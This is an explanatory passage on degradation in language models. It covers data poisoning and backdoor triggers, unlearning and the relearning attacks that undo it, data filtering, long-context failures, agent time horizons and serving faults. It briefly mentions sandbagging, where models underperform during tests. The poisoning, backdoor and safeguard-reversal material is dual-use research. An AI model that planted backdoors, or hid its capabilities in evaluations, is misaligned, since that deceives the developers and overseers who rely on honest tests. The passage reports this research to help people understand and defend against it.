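Poisoning means deliberately adding harmful data to a model's training data. An attacker may try to lower the model's overall performance, or to make it fail only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The trigger and the response it produces are together called a backdoor.

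General damage shows up in ordinary tests and depends heavily on how much of the data is bad. In the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, which describes a simple model and not a deliberate attack, the lasting error grows with the square of the share of bad data, so one bad example in a million would have almost no effect. A backdoor can leave ordinary test scores unchanged. It also probably needs far fewer bad examples, because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to correct the model's response to it.

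Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data.

Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when their training data included 250 planted documents. The attack failed with 100. Successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text noticeably worse.

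The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that share would be about 600 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues used. A larger training set therefore offers less protection than the earlier assumption implies, and it gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

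The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could get the documents past a developer's filters, because they put them straight into the training set. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more examples. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted examples.

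The absolute number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Scores on standard capability tests barely changed. A backdoor is a dormant fault that a test without the trigger doesn't activate.

### Keeping bad data out

The simplest protection against model collapse is to keep the original human data and include it in every new training set. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading developers already hold large collections of human text. But an archive contains nothing about later events, so developers also need new text, and models write a growing share of it.

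Provenance records help with new text by showing where each document came from, when it originated, and whether a model wrote it. They also let a developer trace which models were trained on a source that later proves bad. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share this information, because nobody yet knows how to track generated text at scale. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a model's writing, could fill some gaps, but Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers use them.

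Without records of where text came from, a developer has to judge the text itself. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a collection of unknown origin with text from before AI writing became common. Its score combines the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Legal documents and computer code can look suspicious because they are naturally repetitive. The first method for setting the score's threshold flagged four times as many clean collections as intended, but a revised method came close to the target.

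Filtering can also remove too much. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned models on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy at their small scale, but they saw a risk of harm from discarding more text than was synthetic. Their method assumes no attacker. A score for a whole collection would be unlikely to reveal an attacker's 250 documents among many millions.

Quality filters can also miss harm associated with a post's popularity. In the Twitter/X data, popularity was only weakly related to the quality of a post's content, yet it predicted damage to reasoning better than length did. Xing and colleagues therefore suggest screening social media text by engagement as well as by content.

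A developer can also measure the effect of doubtful data directly by training two copies of the same model, one on the doubtful data and one on the same amount of trusted data. Any difference in performance larger than the normal variation between training runs comes from the data. Without their control posts, Xing and colleagues would have attributed the whole drop in science performance to the junk data.

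Such trials are practical mainly at small scale, where the results can mislead. Kang and colleagues, for example, found that a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text only later in training, so a short trial would have made the mixture look worse. Trials also need separate scores for rare subjects, since model collapse affects those first. They will not reveal a backdoor unless the test questions include the trigger.

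## Removing a capability on purpose

Sound data can also teach a model things its developer doesn't want it to know. A model trained on enough virology could help someone misuse a pathogen, so a developer may want to remove that knowledge but keep the rest of biology. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also gives legal reasons for removal, citing the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and copyright lawsuits over training text.

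The removal has to be more durable when the model's weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen every request and answer. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy, and nobody can recall the copies, so a removal that a short fine-tuning run can reverse offers little protection.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. For Ren and colleagues, the ideal result is the model that the original training would have produced without those data. Repeating that training is usually too expensive, so most methods fine-tune the existing model on two sets of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. In the basic version, training minimises

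−(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set),

where λ sets the importance of the second goal. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the forget set while it holds down the loss on the retain set.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, raising the model's loss on the forget set. It has no natural stopping point because the loss has no upper limit. The loss on an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so cutting the probability from 50% to 5% raises the loss by 2.3, and cutting it to 0.5% adds another 2.3. Training can keep lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this damages other skills. A variant called negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a forget loss that levels off once the answer is much less likely than in the original model.

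Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, scrambles the model's internal state instead. If h is the list of activations at a chosen block, u a fixed random list of the same length and c a scaling factor, the forget loss is

‖h − c·u‖².

Minimising the forget term makes hazardous text produce the same meaningless activations whatever the text is about, so later blocks receive little information about its content. A retain term keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

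A third approach edits only the components that the skill depends on. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They copy one component's activations from the model's run on one question into its run on the other, in both directions. If the swap changes how strongly the model favours the right answer, that component matters. In Qwen3-8B, the top fifth of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect, so the skill was concentrated in those components but not confined to them. Their method, LOCUS, then changes about 1% of the weights within the important components and avoids changes that would affect the retain set.

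Das and Roy measured the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a four-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 39.8% but kept only 87.4%. Neither method lowered the score to the 25% expected from guessing.

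### Testing whether the skill is gone

A low score immediately after removal is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, as it is after ordinary fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels of removal. At the first, the model stops giving the answers to ordinary questions about the material. At the second, its internal representations of the material are weaker. The model matches one that never trained on the data only at the third level, true forgetting.

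Many methods seem to stop at the first level. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much each unit in a model contributed to the right answer before and after unlearning. Erasing a fact should weaken the units that support the answer. With most methods, those units changed relatively little, while other units began to suppress the answer. The fact was still in the weights, and later training could remove the suppression.

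A short retraining run, like the one on the invoice sorter, checks whether the skill is gone. Researchers measure how fast the skill returns, and they should give the same training to a model that never had it. If the unlearned model picks up the skill much faster, the skill was only suppressed.

Comparison with a model trained without the forgotten facts is essential when the retraining data contain those facts, because any model will eventually learn them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes this comparison. Its method slowed relearning more than gradient ascent or NPO did, but the model still learned the facts faster than one that had never trained on them.

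In a stricter version of the test, researchers make the model unlearn the whole forget set, retrain it on 80% of the set and test it on the other 20%. The retraining facts come from the same field but don't include the test answers, so if the model recovers those answers, they must have still been in the weights after unlearning or been easy to guess.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on facts about celebrities. Gradient ascent cut a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model's accuracy from 92% to zero. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, the model answered 68% of the remaining forgotten questions correctly. Retraining instead on 1,000 general instruction examples unrelated to the forget set brought accuracy back to 17%, so a user could partly undo this unlearning by accident. A method that penalises newly learned suppression of the answer limited the recovery to 15% after the first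 kind of retraining and 13% after the second.

A model can also pass the test because unlearning has badly damaged its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on WMDP, while some other versions regained little, but only because of this damage. Slow recovery is evidence of erasure only if the model still performs well on everything else.

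### Why removal is often reversible

Training a model to be less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" can weaken that fact, but it can also weaken the model's general concept of a capital. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that an update meant to suppress the fact that Paris is the capital of France also suppressed the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

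A small example shows why this makes unlearning reversible. Suppose three activations stand for "capital city", "France" and "Spain". Asking for the capital of France produces (3, 1, 0), and asking for the capital of Spain produces (3, 0, 1). An unlearning update on the France question lowers the score of each question's answer by an amount found by multiplying that question's activations by the matching ones for the France question and adding the products. The score for Paris falls by 3×3 + 1×1 = 10, and the score for Madrid falls by 3×3 = 9.

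Someone now retrains the model on Spain alone until Madrid is back to normal. A full update based on the Spanish question would raise Madrid by 10, so this takes 0.9 of an update. It also raises Paris by 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. This reverses about four-fifths of the loss on Paris, although the retraining data included nothing about France.

CIR removes the shared part before it calculates the update. In the example, that leaves (0, 1, 0), which lowers Paris without changing Madrid and so leaves no damage for retraining on Spain to repair. In a real model, CIR finds the average activations on the forget set and the directions in which they vary most, and treats both as shared. It does the same for the gradients.

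Sondej and Yang also carried out 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. They recorded each model's WMDP score at the point where its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining never raised the score above that level, but it could usually reverse drops in the score that came after that point.

On biology questions, the drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best older method. This headline figure needs care because the older method's remaining drop was less than one percentage point. Accuracy on a four-choice test can fall by at most 75 points before it goes below chance, and 75 divided by 80 is less than one.

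Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, extended the explanation. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor directions. Their analysis gives the share reversed as roughly

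1 − exp(−k σ² T),

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. If kσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, a method they call minor component unlearning (MCU). The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on the biology part of WMDP, with retraining on different facts. "Layer scrambling" is a forget loss that Sondej and Yang designed for the layers that follow attention, which store much of a model's factual knowledge.

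| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Layer scrambling | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Layer scrambling with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Layer scrambling with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, MCU lowered the score after retraining only from 58.8% to 57.5%. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the score by another 3.3 points, or at most five questions if the test set was about as large as the 144 biology questions that Sondej and Yang used. The benefit was larger in cybersecurity, where the score after retraining fell from 37.2% to 31.6%.

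The cybersecurity result is also evidence against the 0.1% rule. With CIR alone, the model's loss on general text rose by only 0.1%, but retraining raised its cybersecurity score from 20.2% to 37.2%. Sondej and Yang had measured disruption on text closer to the subject being removed, which may be a more sensitive check.

A score of 26.4% is close to chance, which is good evidence that little usable knowledge remained. But the right baseline may be somewhat above 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test. Retraining could teach a model such tricks without restoring any biology, and measuring how much they add would require a model that never had the knowledge.

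### A six-point lead after retraining

Das and Roy ran their own retraining test on LOCUS, using 100 held-out biology examples. The table shows Qwen3-8B's score on WMDP-Bio and its margin above chance as a share of the original model's margin. The original model scored 64.8%, or 39.8 points above chance.

| Retraining steps | Gradient ascent: score | Gradient ascent: share of advantage | LOCUS: score | LOCUS: share of advantage |
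|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 35% | 37.8% | 32% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 69% | 40.1% | 38% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 90% | 44.5% | 49% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 97% | 51.2% | 66% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 99% | 58.4% | 84% |

After 100 steps, the LOCUS model is 6.1 points behind. That gap is well beyond the variation between runs, about one point, but it is small for a safeguard. The model has regained 20.6 of the 27 points it lost, and its score is still rising. The gap was 16.5 points after 25 steps, so the measured advantage depends heavily on when the test stops.

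The effect of LOCUS is better expressed as time. The gradient-ascent model reached 58.4% after about 20 steps, so LOCUS made recovery roughly five times slower, but someone who can run 20 steps can almost certainly run 100. Das and Roy claim slower recovery, not deletion, and they didn't retrain a model that had never learned the material for comparison.

Their results also show the limits of looking for knowledge inside a model. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the activations in the middle layers. After LOCUS, these classifiers were right only about 31.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 67% to 68% after the older methods. Yet training on 100 examples restored most of the model's score. So few examples can hardly have taught it everything the test covers, so much of the knowledge had probably survived in a form the classifiers couldn't read.

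### Filtering the data before training

A developer can keep knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant text from the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for weapons-related biology in models with 6.9 billion weights. They removed the 8.4% of documents in the main training set that a list of keywords flagged. For the last phase of training, they also tried using a small classifier to restore harmless documents, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and general test scores didn't get worse.

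The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles internal representations much as RMU does, and fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not change their biology scores.

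Even so, the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the harder part for an attacker would be finding good data, since building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000. They don't know how much effort it would take to gather truly dangerous data.

Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead hid individual tokens. An article about farming could then stay in the training set without its sentence about food poisoning. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. Token filtering slightly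 lowered scores in biology, the nearest subject, but not in more distant ones.

Those ratios measure how little the models learned, and the models' advantage under retraining was much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as models treated with RMU, but models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a tenfold advantage for document filtering. Neither ratio is likely to hold for every subject, because medicine is much broader than weapons-related biology and the two groups used different safeguards and measures of recovery. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, whichever method was used.

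Developers can combine filtering with suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent against medical knowledge. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Suppression can therefore make a model harder to teach than one that never saw the data. Stronger suppression raised the loss on the text the model was meant to keep learning from, though this trade-off improved with model size.

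The main drawback of filtering is that developers must decide what to remove before training. Using it to remove something from a finished model means training again from the start, whereas LOCUS took 33 minutes on one GPU. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a more flexible alternative, which confines the hazardous knowledge to a small group of weights during training. The developer can then delete that group to make a safer model for general release and keep the full version for trusted users.

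A model can also get missing knowledge from its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the filtered models an abstract containing the answer to each one. The models did well because they could still read and reason about biology. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore find much of what it had never learned, although its user could often run the same search. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and abstracts together.

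Filtering and CIR both seem better suited to removing facts than tendencies. A precise fact appears in few documents and has fairly specific representations, while rudeness or deception appears throughout human writing. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour.

### Capabilities that only seem lost

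A model can score low on a test without having lost the capability being tested. Some models may underperform when tested and do better in ordinary use, which is known as sandbagging. A short fine-tuning run on correct answers can show whether the capability is still there. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a few examples were enough to bring out hidden capabilities. A service can also hold back a capability without any change to the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A tester who didn't know this could have mistaken the weaker model's answers for a gap in Fable 5's knowledge. Retraining wouldn't correct that mistake, but a record of which model answered each request would.

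## Decline over long inputs and long tasks

A model can also get worse within a single session, even though its weights stay the same. As a conversation or task goes on, the context fills and the model makes more mistakes. Opening a new session with a short context restores its performance but doesn't correct earlier work, so an agent that carries a wrong result into the new session will still go wrong.

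### Long inputs

To answer a question about a long text, a model has to find the relevant part and then use it. Researchers have usually blamed failures on the first step. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that finds everything it needs still does worse when the input is long.

In one study, researchers took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and inserted filler between the information in each problem and the question about it. In a separate check, they asked the models to repeat the information and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as it did without filler. Yet its accuracy on MMLU fell by 24%.

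Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried blank space as filler. They then hid the filler so that the model could attend only to the original problem and question, which were still as far apart as before. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's MMLU score still fell from 63% to 42%. Its score on adding three numbers from a list of 50 fell from 97% to 47%.

Commercial models mostly lost less accuracy when the filler was blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics and Gemini 2.0 gained six. But a Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, which is below chance, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers.

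Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames the content of the added text instead of its length. Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens in the context. If s* is the attention score of the relevant fact and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else, the fact's share is

a = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)).

Suppose the fact contributes 1,000 to the sum and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens contributes 0.1. The fact receives 1,000/1,100 of the attention, or 91%. One rival statement that scores as high as the fact cuts the fact's share to 48%, and two cut it to 32%.

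To test this, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context and asked for the code. Liu kept the length and the sentence's position fixed and varied the surrounding text. Neutral text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing text was similar sentences about codes, some of which gave a different code for the river. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B and those of a smaller test on MMLU.

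| Added text | Finding the code, 32,000 tokens | MMLU, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% |
| Neutral text, visible | 96–99% | 58% |
| Neutral text, hidden from attention | 48–54% | 54% |
| Blank space, visible | – | 36% |
| Competing statements | 11–21% | – |

Contradictory codes caused most of the errors. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models Liu tested found the code at least 97% of the time when no other sentence contradicted it, and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did. The code's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu didn't manipulate attention directly, so its link to the loss is only a correlation.

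Liu holds length fixed and varies the content in a task that requires only lookup, whereas Du and colleagues vary the length in tasks that also require reasoning about what is found. Liu objects mainly to the hidden filler, because training never includes such long gaps. In the lookup task, hiding the filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. The losses with hidden filler therefore don't measure the effect of length alone.

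That objection doesn't apply to the essays, which the models could see and which presumably contained no rival answers. Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning. The results are consistent if contradictory statements are the main danger when a model looks up a fact, while long inputs can disrupt reasoning even without such statements. Most of the evidence is from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so the losses may be smaller in today's leading models.

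### Long answers

Early mistakes in a long answer can cause later ones. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study of more than 50 models that each wrote one long answer. Once 15% of the earlier parts were wrong, only about half of the later parts were right. In another study it cites, when GPT-4o translated computer programs, it left out substantial fragments in 1.7% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and in 47% of excerpts of about 700 lines.

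In Kutomanov's own experiment, seven models copied meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. The experiment separated three kinds of error: losing track of the place in the text, applying a rule wrongly, and changing a word that no rule covered. These errors increased at different rates as the text or the list of rules grew longer, and the pattern differed between models. A single total score would not show an operator which problem to fix. Splitting the text into shorter pieces might help a model that loses its place, but not one that misapplies the rules.

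### How small failure rates compound

An agent can fail most long tasks without getting any worse as it works. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 0.99 per step, the chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve for each agent that relates its success to this human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Because the horizon is measured in human time, an agent with a one-hour horizon may take five minutes or five hours to complete a task of that length.

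The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of the curve in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). An agent with a constant hazard rate per human minute has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the same calculation predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes.

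Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

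METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic. In a March note, METR (2026) gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p as T × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where T is the length at which it succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Curve | Success at 2 hours | Success at 4 hours | 80% success up to | 99% success up to |
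|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 25% | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 32% | 16% | 12 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 33% | 20% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |

A falling hazard makes the agent better at very long tasks but worse at very short ones. The curves differ most at 99%, the level that matters for much practical work. In Hamilton's fits, the gap was wider than in the table. The 99% horizon was 20 times as long under the log-logistic curve as under the Weibull, although both fitted the data about equally well. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

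### Whether the hazard falls or rises

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) seems to contradict Hamilton. Mittal ran nine older models on four artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances or following a hidden chain one link at a time. Seven models always reached a link two steps away, but none reached one 16 steps away more than a third of the time. Across all the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard.

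Accuracy per step, however, also counts steps taken after a run has gone wrong, so it can fall even if the hazard, the chance that a run still on track goes wrong at the next step, stays constant. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% hazard and, once it goes wrong, gets every later step wrong too. Over many 30-step runs, it would get about 90% of the first ten steps right and 60% of the last ten. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from an error, but the figures don't show that the hazard rises during a run.

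Hamilton's result has a different weakness, because it pools tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per hour and half have a hazard of 1.0. The pooled hazard starts at 0.55. After two hours the agent is still on track in 82% of the easy tasks but only 14% of the hard ones, so the pooled hazard is

(0.1 × 0.819 + 1.0 × 0.135) / (0.819 + 0.135) = 0.23.

It has more than halved, although no task's hazard has fallen. Ord raised this possibility in 2025 to explain why human success fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict.

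Mittal's projections probably contain the same effect. At the study's average reliability of 0.61 per step, an agent would complete eight steps only 2% of the time, but Mittal projects success rates of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100. Averaging over combinations of model and task, some of which almost always succeed while others almost always fail, would produce such a slow decline.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks whose hazards are all constant, or from tasks whose hazards all rise. A Weibull fit gives only a lower limit on the shape parameter within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the typical value in Hamilton's analysis. More single attempts at different tasks wouldn't show how the hazard changes within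 each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If each task has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent attempts both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. On the log-logistic curve in the table, the chance of two successes at a one-hour task is then 33%. If each task's hazard rises in proportion to time, the chance is 41%, because the tasks must differ more in difficulty to produce the same overall curve.

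Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For several of the strongest models, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer of METR's two datasets, the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The method also assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done as a complete short task. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 steps and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at the shorter length, but in only 573 of 800 at the longer one. Zhao also compared chains of 48 and 96 steps with gpt-oss-20b, and its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chains.

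Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half on gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B the difference was only 144 tokens. The extra numbers look just like the ones the model must use, so they may compete for attention as Liu describes. But longer lists also led to longer reasoning, and Zhao couldn't separate the two causes.

These experiments also measured the hazard within each run. If the hazard were constant, a model's chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's chance of getting all 48 right was on average 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that. Zhao compared each chain only with itself, so a mix of easy and hard chains can't explain the gap, and the hazard must have risen in at least some chains.

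A pooled hazard can therefore fall while the hazard within individual tasks rises, so the studies don't conflict. Only Zhao's arithmetic experiments directly measure the change within a run. Nobody has yet shown that longer practical tasks make their opening steps harder in the same way.

### Recent time horizons

Time horizons have grown quickly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give GPT-4's as four minutes. Cotra (March 2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks in METR's collection.

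METR added longer tasks in its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI R&D as growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

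The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, the hazard per human minute cannot be constant over the whole range.

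Many of the human times are also estimates. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Their doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. These measurements are therefore better evidence that agents are improving than of how long a particular agent can work unsupervised.

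### Shorter contexts and verified checkpoints

Shortening the context helps if it keeps what the model needs. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant information from a long input, then solve the problem from that copy alone. This method raised its score on school mathematics from 36% to 67% when the input contained about 26,000 tokens of essay filler. It also raised the score from 71% to 76% without filler, so a small part of the gain may come from the copying itself. The method works only when the model can find the information accurately.

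Simply cutting off old text can hurt performance. Mittal gave some agents a shortened history along with a record of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps halved these agents' odds of success, compared with a cut of about a third for agents with the full history. Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before text enters the context, and considers this more important than shortening the text. For instance, when an instruction changes, keeping only the latest version removes the conflict without losing anything the agent needs.

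Results should be checked before they go into a summary for a new session. When Zhao restarted the arithmetic chain at step 25 from the correct intermediate value, Qwen3-8B's failure rate returned to the level of a short task. With a wrong value, every later result would probably have been wrong too. A program can check arithmetic or run tests on code, but a research plan or a legal argument may need a human reviewer.

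Checkpoints within a task extend the same idea. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success at each of 100 steps, and a checker examines its work every ten steps. If the checker finds an error, the agent returns to the last approved state and retries those ten steps once. The table shows the agent's chance of completing the whole task correctly, assuming the checker never rejects correct work and the second attempt is independent of the first.

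| Checking | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Every ten steps, misses half of the faulty segments | 58% |
| Every ten steps, misses a tenth of the faulty segments | 84% |
| Every ten steps, misses none | 91% |

With a perfect checker, the retries add only about 10% to the number of steps, not counting the checks themselves. The gain is smaller when the agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misunderstands a step the same way each time, a second attempt fails too, and the checkpoint can only stop the error from spreading.

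## Worse output from unchanged weights: serving faults and data drift

A model's output can get worse while its weights stay the same, either because the service that runs it has a fault or because the task has changed since training. Opening a new session or restoring old weights doesn't help in either case. A serving fault is an error in the software, settings or hardware between the user and the model, and quality returns once engineers find and fix it. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives, or in the correct answers to them.

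### From request to answer

The table follows a request to a commercial language model through its stages.

| Stage | What normally happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | The app joins the system prompt, the history and the new message, and sets how much the model should reason | A new instruction harms the work, or the app drops part of the history |
| Routing | A load balancer sends the request to one of many servers | The request reaches a server with the wrong configuration |
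| Calculation | Chips compute a probability for every possible next token | Some chips or compilers give different numbers |
| Sampling | Software rules out unlikely tokens and picks one of the rest | The software rules out the best token or lets in an absurd one |
| Next turn | The answer joins the history | The history outgrows the context, and a summary that replaces it loses details |

Many serving faults are obvious. In one incident, after OpenAI changed a configuration, an internal service began connecting repeatedly to a shared system. Valid requests returned error codes, and some ChatGPT users couldn't log in. Operators routinely count errors and delays, so they tend to see such failures quickly. They also have standard remedies. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of real incidents, reports that operators dealt with many of them by rerouting traffic,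 rebalancing servers or adding capacity.

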